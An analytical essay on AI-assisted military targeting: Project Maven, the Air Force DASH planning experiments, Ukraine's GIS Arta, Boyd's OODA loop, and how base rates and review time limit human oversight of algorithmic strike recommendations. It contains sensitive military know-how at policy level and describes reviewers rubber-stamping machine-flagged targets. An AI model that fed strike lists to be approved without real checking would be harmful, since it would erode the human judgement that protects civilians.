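# Machine speed and human intuition in intelligence analysis and the sensor-to-shooter loop

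## The steps from sensor to strike and where people decide

The sensor-to-shooter loop runs from a sensor detecting something to a weapon striking it, then back through an assessment of the result. The sensor may be a satellite, a drone's camera or an antenna that picks up phone calls, and the shooter may be an aircraft, a ship or an artillery battery. Between the two are analysts who interpret what the sensor recorded, specialists who choose and check targets, military lawyers, commanders, and the crews who release the weapon.

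Armed forces now use AI for a growing share of the sorting. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools could turn hours and sometimes days of work into seconds (Craig Jones and Helen Kinsella, *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*, CNA). People had more raw material than they could read well before that. *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield* (Convery, 2021) cites an estimate by Robert Cardillo, a former director of the US agency that analyses satellite images, that reading twenty years of expected commercial imagery by eye would take eight million analysts.

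A machine can propose targets faster than a staff can check them, but the staff is still responsible for each strike. How serious this problem is depends on what each person in the chain has to judge and how much time they have.

### One target through six steps

The US military divides an attack into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The wording goes back to an October 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the phrase became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later.

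Suppose a long truck that may be a mobile missile launcher pulls out from under a road bridge. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out what should happen next.

Finding starts before the truck appears, when commanders decide which kinds of target matter and which areas the sensors will watch. An imagery analyst or a detection algorithm then picks out a vehicle of the right length and outline. At this point the truck is only a candidate for a closer look.

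To fix it, the staff turn more sensors on the truck until they know what it is and where it stands, precisely enough for a weapon. They also make the positive identification in this step, as Italy insisted for newly discovered targets in a comment on NATO's targeting doctrine (2016). The U.S. Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, what it intends to do. A silhouette may be enough to identify the type, but the staff have to infer intent from behaviour, such as the truck's movement relative to friendly troops, which two competent observers may interpret differently. The staff also estimate how long the truck will stay vulnerable, which sets the time limit for everyone later in the process.

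Tracking means continuing to follow the target. If a truck disappears behind a hill and a truck comes out on the other side, it may not be the same one, so the staff may have to repeat the fix and possibly the find.

The target step includes most of the deliberate human checking, and it can be the longest of the six. Staff in the air operations center, the headquarters that runs an air campaign, check the truck against the no-strike list and the restricted target list, and they estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby. Targeteers, who are specially trained to analyse targets, work out which weapon would produce the effect the commander wants. A judge advocate, a military lawyer, advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when a force may fire. Someone with the authority then approves or refuses the strike. As part of this work, target validation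 checks whether the truck matches its description in the record, whether the force may lawfully attack it, and whether the strike still serves any purpose. The Air Force wants validation to continue until the weapon is used or the target comes off the list.

In the engage step, the staff confirm again that the truck is hostile and send the order to the crew, who have to receive and understand it. Crews and their units also do some checking. Before a planned mission, the unit's planners and intelligence specialists are supposed to verify the coordinates, elevation and fuse settings, and to raise any conflict they find in the order.

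Analysts begin their assessment with video of the impact, then check later images for secondary explosions, collapsed structures or renewed activity. This can be slow. After NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, experts had to visit sites on foot to determine whether aircraft had hit real Serbian vehicles or decoys, and whether the Serbs had dragged wrecks away, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Until someone does this work, a strike on a wrongly identified target can remain recorded as a success.

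Who gives final approval for a strike depends on the mission and the target. The joint force commander, who directs the whole campaign, can delegate engagement authority to the air component commander, who can pass it on to the chief of combat operations. For a mission in the daily plan, the weapon's operator normally holds that authority. If the target appeared after take-off, the crew may have to wait for a controller to clear them. Some politically sensitive targets need approval from above the joint force commander. The U.S. Air Force wants the authority held by whichever post has the best information and direct communication with the crew.

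### What an analyst asks and what a targeting cell asks

Intelligence analysis feeds every one of these steps, but it follows its own cycle. In Convery's description, people plan what they need to know, collect raw information, extract what is relevant, analyse it, and pass a finished product to whoever asked for it, whose next question starts the cycle again. Analysts learn to raise their confidence in an answer step by step, by questioning their assumptions and looking for alternative explanations. They are trying to establish what is true and how sure anyone can be of it, while a targeting cell is deciding whether to act now.

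"Probably a launcher, moderate confidence" is an acceptable finding for an analyst, who can revise it in the next report. The targeting cell must use it to decide whether to strike, and a strike cannot be undone. Delay matters little to the analyst, but it may cause the cell to lose its target. General John Jumper, who led the Air Force's Air Combat Command in 2000, expressed the cell's view when he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that "no target ever died in the collection process." Convery, who favours more automation, worries that analysts who do not trust machine-made findings may become the "choke point" of the whole chain.

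American doctrine checks the two questions separately. In vetting, the wider intelligence community verifies the intelligence and analysis behind a proposed target. Validation then checks whether the target still matters and whether attacking it would be lawful. A well-vetted target can fail validation, for instance because the rules of engagement have changed. Conversely, a strike can look lawful but rest on a mistake about what a building is for. The U.S. Air Force says that sensors can detect a target's physical features, but that its function "most often cannot be directly observed" and conclusions about it can involve a good deal of speculation. An algorithm that reliably recognises trucks from their physical features does not establish what they are being used for.

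### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

How much of this checking takes place depends heavily on when planners learn of the target. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to include in a scheduled order. The order for one day of air operations usually takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare, so a headquarters commonly works on about five at once, from the order for the day being assessed to the order for the day for which strategists are still setting objectives. Vetting, legal review and the estimate of civilian harm fit into those three or four days of preparation.

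Dynamic targeting covers targets that come up too late for the plan and planned targets whose circumstances have changed. The whole process may have to finish in minutes. The Air Force explicitly calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles. Planners can schedule a strike on a mobile launcher whose movements they can predict, and a building can become a dynamic target when a wanted person walks in.

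The two are supposed to differ only in timing, with staff taking the same steps and satisfying the same law. To save time, the U.S. Air Force recommends that staff work on several steps at once, that aircraft stand ready in advance, and that commanders state their priorities and acceptable risks before any target appears. These measures don't remove any checks, but they do change them, because a lawyer who works while others are still identifying the truck is advising on an identification that may still change. The Air Force also warns that staff caught up in the daily rhythm can lose sight of what the strikes are for, and that execution can "devolve into blind target servicing."

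### How the chain became shorter

Armed forces wanted faster targeting long before they had AI. CNA's commentators write that in the Second World War, it could take weeks or even months to get from taking aerial photographs to assembling a file on a target. That was tolerable for factories and rail yards, which didn't move. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles from launchers that drove off immediately afterwards, and by the time American radar had located a launcher, it could be miles away.

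By 1999 the United States could sometimes do much better. During the Kosovo campaign, a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft could turn aside to photograph a new spot and send the images to analysts in California. The analysts forwarded their findings to an operations center in Italy, where officers decided whether to strike. The process took about 12 minutes at its quickest, but Jumper wanted "single-digit minutes."

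Armed drones removed the handoff between sensor and shooter. In November 2002, the CIA used a Predator to kill Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harithi, al-Qaeda's leader in Yemen. The aircraft that watched the target also carried the missile, so nobody had to pass the target to another shooter. The U.S. Air Force notes that with such aircraft the find and fix steps can happen at nearly the same time, and that targeting and engagement may not need lengthy coordination or approval. Some of the time saved had been spent waiting, but some was time when other people would have looked at the target.

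Drones also produced more video than analysts could watch, and by 2010 the US Air Force worried about "swimming in sensors and drowning in data." In response, the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, which applied machine learning to the backlog and led to the Maven Smart System, now the main US platform for AI-assisted targeting. White (2026), writing for the U.S. Army War College, says Maven's tools turn sensor feeds into targets faster than any analyst could. Officials reported that Project Convergence, a 2020 Army trial, cut the time between sensor and shooter from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, with a person still approving the shot. Convery points out that this was a single engagement in a test environment.

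Earlier gains in speed came largely from transmitting images and moving weapons faster. Maven and similar systems also speed up interpretation, which analysts had previously done themselves.

### Boyd's decision cycle

Officers who argue for speed often appeal to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who described combat as a contest between decision cycles. Each side repeatedly observes, orients itself, decides and acts, in a cycle usually called the OODA loop. Boyd's briefings, collected in Air University's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, do make the case for tempo. He concluded from flight tests of the YF-16 and YF-17 prototype fighters that the pilot who can switch manoeuvres faster wins. He extended the idea to war in general, arguing that an opponent who cannot keep up with events becomes confused, doubts his own picture of them and eventually cannot function.

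Boyd called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop" because it shapes the other three steps. He used the term for the way a person makes sense of what is happening by comparing it with experience, upbringing and culture. Orientation governs what people look for and which choices occur to them. A staff with a false picture of the enemy will therefore collect evidence for that picture, and going through the loop faster will not correct it.

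Boyd was also scornful of equipment as a cure. After several American failures, including the abandoned 1980 attempt to rescue hostages in Iran, he observed that the institutional response was more sensors, computers and fusion centers. He wanted commanders and subordinates to share so much experience that they needed few explicit instructions. Speed would follow from that understanding, and he warned that speed without it leads to confusion and finally chaos. In Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness*, his associate Chuck Spinney says that Boyd cared about quickness in the interaction with an opponent, and that a focus on absolute speed can mislead people.

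Much of what Boyd meant by orientation is intuition, which means judging by recognising a pattern, without consciously working through the steps. An analyst uses it when she feels that a convoy "looks wrong" before she can explain why.

White argues that AI is now breaking down the separate steps of the cycle. Displays that combine data from many sensors merge observing and orienting into one act of recognition. Forecasting software then predicts the enemy's move, and in the last stage a prediction that passes a preset confidence level triggers the action automatically. The person's part is to set that level beforehand. White thinks the armed forces are heading this way because threats move fast, and he fears systems that predict what will happen without understanding why. A reader replied beneath the article that a combined picture is just better observation and that orientation has been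 skipped. Boyd's own slides support the reader. When a screen labels the truck "launcher", the officer still has only an observation, and somebody has to ask whether a launcher makes sense on that road on that day.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most military AI in the targeting chain is decision-support software, which sorts data and makes recommendations but leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without needing a further human decision. Both can use the same recognition algorithm, but with decision-support software a person must decide whether to act on the algorithm's output before any attack.

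People usually describe that difference by the human's position relative to the loop. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it, as in some missile defences. With a human out of the loop, no person takes part. These terms do not exactly match official ones. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared them with the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which calls an on-the-loop weapon a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" and uses "autonomous weapon system" for both supervised and unsupervised weapons.

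DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, grants that the phrase "human in the loop" is appealing because it expresses a complicated relation simply. But such labels show only whether a machine needs permission or can be stopped, not how much the person knows or how long he or she has to think. Human Rights Watch addressed this problem by classing some on-the-loop weapons as out of the loop when supervision is too limited to count. The same problem arises with decision support, even though a person approves every strike.

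Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, made with the AI Now Institute, works through such a case. The story is fictional, but its makers say advanced militaries already use the technology it describes. Algorithms flag a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. A phone enters the area and sends a message. The duty translator is unavailable, and software translates the message as containing the words "launching soon". The system links the phone to a 30-year-old man and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, just enough to class him as an enemy fighter. An analyst has three minutes to review the social media posts, contacts and location records behind the score and confirm or reject it. He looks at some of the evidence, skips the rest and confirms the score. The case shows that a system can meet the definition of a human in the loop even when the human has checked only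 some of the evidence the system presented. Because the case is fictional, it doesn't show how often this happens.

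## How much time machines save, and at which steps

AI has saved the most time in the parts of the kill chain where staff gather data, move it between computers and compare the available weapons. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that before such software his people spent about 3 percent of their time analysing data and 97 percent "just to get the damn data together." His figures are an impression rather than the result of a time study, and he helped build the software that replaced the old process. Still, they are consistent with the description of the system in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

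### Maven from data feed to damage report

Maven first brings the data together. In 2024 the system at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, according to Katrina Manson, a journalist and author of a book on Project Maven. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The sources include drone video, satellite and ground radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Many come from equipment with its own data format, and analysts used to check separate systems, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different places. Converting the formats saves a lot of labour and involves no judgement about any target.

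Computer vision models then search live drone or satellite video for possible targets and put a yellow box around each one. A Carnegie Endowment discussion of Maven's origins describes five people who did this by eye, watching drone feeds all day, and still missed a lot. During one live American raid, an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen, according to Lawfare, although most of Maven's detections at that early stage were wrong. Analysts are still responsible for confirming the labels, so the software saves them some searching but adds checking.

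Maven places the detections on a shared map, alongside friendly forces and other intelligence. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff had previously needed eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. That number is approximate, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports it as "six, eight, ten."

Since late 2024, users have also been able to query the data through a large language model. The first was Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, has since fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on its use. An analyst can ask a question in English, search uploaded documents, or have the model look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can request a list of targets such as radar stations or missile batteries and have the system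 rank them by importance. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that the models can also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. This goes well beyond retrieving and counting data, because sensors don't record intent.

When a user selects a target, Maven proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. This is mostly arithmetic on known quantities, and software does it well if the quantities are right and nothing important is missing.

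A person then has to approve the strike. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, operators use a screen called the Target Workbench to approve or reject targets, rank them and send out the orders. The request also travels up the chain of command inside the software, so it reaches the right officer sooner, but the officer needs as long as before to read and consider it.

After the strike, Maven can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to Klare. The time saved again comes from handling reports faster. If the first damage report is wrong, the new list will repeat the mistake.

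CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality." It bases this on what the interface lets people do and cites no test comparing the quality of judgements made with and without Maven.

### What the speed figures count

The best-documented saving is in staff. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which progressed from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's urgent-target cell, which had more than 2,000 people supporting it. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise.

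The comparison is limited because the 2003 cell worked in a war, against an enemy who hid, while the corps shot at practice targets on its own schedule. Probasco deliberately leaves out operational details and doesn't define "performance," although she notes that the corps' commander judged progress by how efficient targeting was. A hundredfold cut in staff is also not the same as a hundredfold gain in speed. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, far fewer people can notice when something is wrong.

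Army leaders hope that firing units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to strike. If all 20 people in a cell did nothing but make these decisions, each decision would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's time.

The most widely repeated numbers come from NGA officials. Hvylya, citing an excerpt of Manson's book, reports that American forces went from hitting under 100 targets a day to 1,000 with computer vision, and then to 5,000 once language models were added. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives the same numbers as targets the system could process in a day. CSIS cites an unnamed NGA official for a tenfold gain in targeting speed from computer vision and a further fivefold gain from language models. Targets hit, targets processed and targeting speed are different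 measures. NGA, which supplied the numbers, also produced Maven's computer-vision models.

The figure of 5,000 a day is unlikely to be a rate of actual strikes, given the numbers from the war against Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Defense officials claim more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Stanley credits Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That averages about 340 a day, roughly a fifteenth of the claimed capacity. The supply of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets, rather than the software, probably limited the number of strikes.

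It is also uncertain how many of the first day's strikes Maven made possible. Manson says in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the 1,000 strikes were not necessarily the result of AI, although she confirmed in her reporting that the military was using Maven. Planners are likely to have prepared many of the targets for a campaign's opening day in advance, and the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range.

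All of these numbers measure output, not the share of targets that were correctly identified. The White House said that all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, while news organisations reported the destruction of civilian facilities. The first day's strikes included one on a girls' school in Minab, and a total of targets struck does not distinguish such a strike from a hit on a missile battery.

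### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has directly compared people and software in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The experiments deal with a later part of the chain, when the crew already has a target and must decide how to attack it. The plan they need, called a course of action, assigns aircraft and weapons and works out the route and support required. After the first experiment, in 2025, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

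For DASH 2, in July 2025, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to write software that matches weapons to targets. The developers watched crews work without machine help, built their tools, and then compared human-only teams with teams that had the software. Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates this as a 400-fold difference in plans per minute.

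Some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software chose without accounting for cloud. Such an error is hard to catch because the plan looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know both the weapon and the weather. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. It also reports that in one case 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent.

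Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At 70 percent validity, about 90 of every 300 would be unusable. If an officer spent only 30 seconds on each solution, reading all 300 for one problem would take two and a half hours. The officer would instead look at the first few, so the software's ranking would largely determine which solution was chosen.

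At DASH 3 in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems such as protecting a disabled Navy ship or moving aircraft away from a damaged base. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took around 19 minutes to develop courses of action, and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options met that standard.

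Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the participants under stress and outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The people and the software had the same 20 or so pages of briefing material, but the people forgot parts of it under pressure. The company behind the 97 percent figure had cleaned every spreadsheet in the briefing package and translated the written guidance for its algorithm beforehand.

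The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, and the official account gives no average for the tools. Weather, which had caused problems for the software in DASH 2, was not fully part of the simulation. The organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed, so it is hard to tell whether the developers had solved the earlier problem or the test had mostly avoided it. The low human score still matters, because staff working on unfamiliar problems under time pressure got more than half of their plans wrong, and they will face the same conditions in real wars. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the machine's plans as 80 percent solutions and a good place to start.

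Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, making one instantaneous would shorten the process by less than 8 percent.

In May 2026 the Air Force began to join up the steps with an experiment called MASH, which linked three kinds of tool. The first recommended what could be done about a target, the second ranked the means of doing it, and the third added the supporting forces (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Captain Adam Sochia, a participant, said his team could now complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. This is one officer's experience and not a finding, since the data were still being analysed when Ohlund spoke about the results in DefenseScoop's *Air Force,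 Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Sochia's five- to sixfold gain is much smaller than the 400-fold figure for a single function, as one would expect when other parts of the work still take time.

### Ukraine's Delta and GIS Arta

Ukraine has cut similar delays during the war, mostly through better communication. Its Delta system gives units a common picture of the battlefield. Briefly's *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking* relays an interview with Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defence minister speaking for the ministry that uses the system. He says that detecting a Russian target and passing on the data for a strike could take as long as 72 hours before Delta, and now takes minutes. The worst delays, he says, were between the person who saw the target and the people who could fire at it.

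GIS Arta does for artillery some of what Maven's pairing tool does for aircraft. It takes positions from drones, rangefinders, smartphones and radar and chooses the most suitable weapon, which earned it the nickname "Uber for artillery." In 2022, Asia Business Daily's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program* reported that the system cut the time from receiving a location to starting an attack from 20 minutes to one or two. Asia Times put the shortened time at 30 to 45 seconds. Both times are measured from after someone has located the enemy, so they leave out most of the work of finding and identifying targets. Asia Times also notes that verifying the target complicates the process, and that for American forces this includes considering harm to civilians.

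Other figures suggest that the reported speedup depends as much on how slow a force was to begin with as on the software. A NATO official said that Ukrainian crews could prepare a German-made howitzer to fire in 50 seconds, while German and Dutch crews needed 20 minutes, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO calls new software developed by Ukrainian Army an “Artillery Uber”*. Cooper's *….and now something entirely different…* reports that Kropyva, a related Ukrainian system, cut the time for unplanned targets by two-thirds, to one minute, which implies a starting point of about three minutes rather than 20.

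### Why the human step becomes the bottleneck

A large speedup on one task can produce a much smaller speedup overall, because the other steps still take as long as before. Suppose a chain takes 120 minutes, of which 100 are work that suits a machine, such as searching images, merging data and calculating routes. People spend the other 20 judging what the target is and whether to strike it. If software does the first part 50 times faster, that part takes two minutes and the whole chain takes 22. The chain is then about 5.5 times faster, and the human share of the time rises from 17 percent to 91 percent.

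Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a machine can do a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If *p* is five-sixths, this chain can become at most six times faster, however fast the software is.

| Case | Machine-suited work | Human judgement | Whole chain | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chain | 100 min | 20 min | 120 min | 17% |
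| Software 50 times faster | 2 min | 20 min | 22 min | 91% |
| Software 500 times faster | 0.2 min | 20 min | 20.2 min | 99% |
| Software 50 times faster, judgement halved | 2 min | 10 min | 12 min | 83% |

Once the software is 50 times faster, making it another ten times faster saves less than two minutes, while halving the 20-minute human check saves ten. A commander who wants a still shorter chain can cut almost nothing except the check. It was a small part of the original wait but is now nearly all of it, so it looks like the cause of the delay even though the person is working as fast as before.

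The number of candidates also puts pressure on reviewers. In the old chain, the preparatory work produced a candidate every 100 minutes, so one reviewer who needed 20 minutes for each had time to spare. The faster software can produce one every two minutes. To keep up, the headquarters would need ten reviewers, or it would have to discard candidates, let them queue, or spend less time on each.

Careful checking is feasible even in a large war. At Iran's average of about 340 targets a day, spending 20 minutes on each would take about 113 hours, which 14 people could cover in eight-hour shifts. The real number would be higher, since a lawyer, an analyst and a targeteer may all have to look at the same target. Checking 5,000 targets a day at the same pace would take more than 200 people. A cell of 20, the small headcount that makes the Scarlet Dragon result so impressive, would have less than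 two minutes for each of those 5,000 targets if it worked the same shifts.

This calculation assumes that judgement takes as long as it did before, but it may now take less time or more. Some of those 20 minutes may have been spent looking for documents, and a shared map would shorten that search without any loss of care. But a reviewer may also need extra time to work out why the machine flagged something. According to GZERO Media, Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea of the machine's reasons. One targeter doesn't show how common this is, but approving targets this way lets people keep pace with the machine without extra staff or a formal change to the rules.

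The software doesn't force commanders to shorten the check, so they could use the 98 minutes saved to examine each target more closely. The reported successes suggest other priorities. Sochia's team used the time to complete more taskings, and the 18th Airborne Corps used the gain to work with fewer people. Maven has grown from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, and the U.S. Army has been developing an eight-hour course for the soldiers who will operate it. Many of these users never approve a target. The Marines, for example, also use Maven to file routine situation reports.

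### When speed has military value

The value of a saved minute depends on what the target will do in that minute. Brigadier General John Cogbill, Central Command's deputy director of operations, therefore overgeneralizes when he says that "shortening kill chains is universally good," as Hvylya quotes him.

For a target that moves, speed matters only until the chain can finish before the target leaves. If a missile launcher stays in one place for 30 minutes, the 120-minute chain is too slow and the 22-minute chain is fast enough, so the software makes the strike possible. Cutting another ten minutes from the human check gains nothing against this launcher, but it would make a strike possible against one that leaves after 15 minutes. The staff are supposed to estimate how long a target will stay when they fix its location.

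Incoming fire is different because every minute of delay gives the enemy battery more time to kill friendly troops. The crews who fire back are also in danger, since the enemy can trace their shells. According to New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia*, GIS Arta lets Ukrainian guns set up, fire and move on within minutes, before Russian artillery can hit them. On some parts of the front, Russia had 20 guns for every Ukrainian one, and Ukraine could not risk losing guns by being slow. Firing is also strong evidence of what a target is, so there is usually less to establish than with a parked truck.

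Klare reports that US military officials also value Maven's speed over a whole campaign, because it lets them select and reselect targets fast enough to stop Iran from rebuilding its forces. This is an argument for many strikes a day, which a headquarters can achieve by having more reviewers work in parallel, without shortening individual checks.

Speed matters least against fixed buildings. The White House's list of targets struck in Iran included 1,450 belonging to the country's industrial base. A factory will normally be in the same place an hour later, and planners may have known about it for years. Speed can still matter if, for example, the enemy is about to move weapons out or the aircraft overhead is running low on fuel. In most other cases, an extra 20 minutes of checking does the attacker little harm, and staff can do much of it before the operation begins.

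## How automated sorting of intelligence produces errors

The share of flagged objects that the software has labelled correctly depends on the alert threshold someone sets and, even more, on how rare real targets are among the things it searches. The speed figures do not measure this share.

### From an image to an alert

A detector is a program that searches images for a type of object, such as a missile launcher. Developers train it on many pictures in which people have marked the launchers, adjusting it until its output matches the marks. It then scores each candidate patch of a new image, often between 0 and 1, with higher scores for patches that look more like the marked launchers. The long truck that pulled out from under the bridge might score 0.62.

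Analysts can read the score as a 62 percent chance that the truck is a launcher only if someone has tested the detector on known cases and found that about 62 of every 100 objects with that score were launchers. Even then, the percentage is accurate only where launchers are about as common as they were in the test. A US Army officer writes in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that AI "produces probability" rather than certainty, but a raw detector score may not even be a probability.

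A threshold turns the score into an alert. The same image of the truck gets a box on the screen at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. The system in Airwars' fictional case would not have classed the man as an enemy fighter if its threshold had been eight instead of seven. If the screen shows only the label, the analyst cannot tell a borderline case from a clear one.

Lowering the threshold finds more real launchers, because some are partly under trees or at an odd angle and score poorly. It also flags fuel tankers and timber trucks. These are false positives, which are objects the software wrongly flags as targets. Precision is the share of flagged objects that the software labels correctly.

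### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a detector searches a region with 100,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. It finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,900 objects. The staff receive 90 true alerts and 999 false ones, so the detector's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is 90 / 1,089, or about 8 percent.

The developers could truthfully call this detector 99 percent accurate, since it classifies 98,991 of the 100,000 objects correctly. A program that never flagged anything would be more accurate, classifying 99,900 correctly. If staff spent 20 minutes on each of the detector's alerts, they would need 363 hours, including 333 on false ones. Reviewers who keep finding nothing may also start checking alerts less carefully.

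In general, if *b* is the share of objects that are real targets (the base rate), *d* the share of targets that the detector finds and *f* the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, then

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The base rate, here the share of vehicles that are launchers, can matter more than the quality of the detector. At a missile base with 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them launchers, the same software would give 90 true alerts and 9 false ones, so its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, would be 91 percent. Precision measured on a test range full of military vehicles is therefore a poor guide to precision in a province where most vehicles are farm trucks.

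Moving the threshold changes *d* and *f* together. The rates in this table are invented, but real detectors face the same trade-off.

| Threshold | Launchers found | Other objects flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 5% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% |

The best row depends on what happens after the alert. A low threshold makes sense if an alert only sends a drone for a second look and a missed launcher could destroy a city block. The same threshold would be reckless if alerts went almost directly onto a strike list.

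### When a second source helps

A second sensor can remove most of the false alerts without a higher threshold. Suppose a radar with the same error rates examines the 1,089 flagged objects. It confirms 81 of the 90 launchers and only about 10 of the 999 other objects, which raises the precision to about 89 percent. However, the number of missed launchers rises from 10 to 19.

This works only if the radar's mistakes are independent of the camera's. Two detectors trained on the same images will probably both mistake the same tankers for launchers. If the second shares all of the first one's errors, precision stays at 8 percent, and the second detector only makes the staff more confident. Even if the second sensor repeats just a tenth of the first one's false alerts, about 109 false alerts remain and precision is 43 percent instead of 89.

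Software that fuses sources can make the same mistake in its arithmetic. Launchers are 90 times as likely as other objects to trigger this detector (90 percent against 1 percent), so each independent alert multiplies the odds that an object is a launcher by 90. The odds start at 1 to 999. One alert raises them to 90 to 999, a probability of 8 percent, and a second raises them to 8,100 to 999, or 89 percent. If a single alert reaches the headquarters twice, once directly and once in an ally's report that doesn't name its source, software that counts it as two alerts will show an 89 percent chance that a truck is a launcher when the real chance is 8 percent.

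The 179 sources that fed Maven in 2024 were not necessarily independent. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes a related distortion, in which one platform floods the data stream with readings from a single sensor in one area, and both people and computers then give that sensor too much weight. There can also be too little data, because some opponents are better than others at avoiding collection. An area with few enemy symbols on a map may only be one where the sensors work poorly.

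### Why detectors do worse in the field

Real error rates also change from place to place. Probasco and colleagues illustrate this with overhead images of Houston, Russia and Germany from research on finding flooded buildings. A model trained on the Houston images would not necessarily work on the others, because the landscapes differ so much. They also point out that models for predicting shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. For a launcher detector, the change might be snow, a different camera angle or a new paint scheme. Operators will notice if the software stops finding anything, but they may miss the error if it draws plausible boxes around the wrong vehicles.

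The US military could measure this decline, but the public has little data on it. CSIS's description of Maven gives no error rates, and *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* reports none for any fielded detector. It recommends keeping records of how each system performs and giving them to specialists who can judge whether a unit should keep using it. *AI for Military Decision Making*, a later CSET brief, repeats this advice. Such records are useful only if someone later determines what the flagged objects were.

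Rare targets are particularly difficult for software to identify because armed forces hide their most valuable weapons, leaving developers with few pictures to train on. Simulated pictures can make up for the shortage when engineers understand the physics, as they do for missiles, tanks and aircraft, but simulating how people behave is much harder. Where examples are few, Probasco and colleagues consider traditional intelligence analysis more valuable than the software, because an analyst can draw on a richer understanding of the situation.

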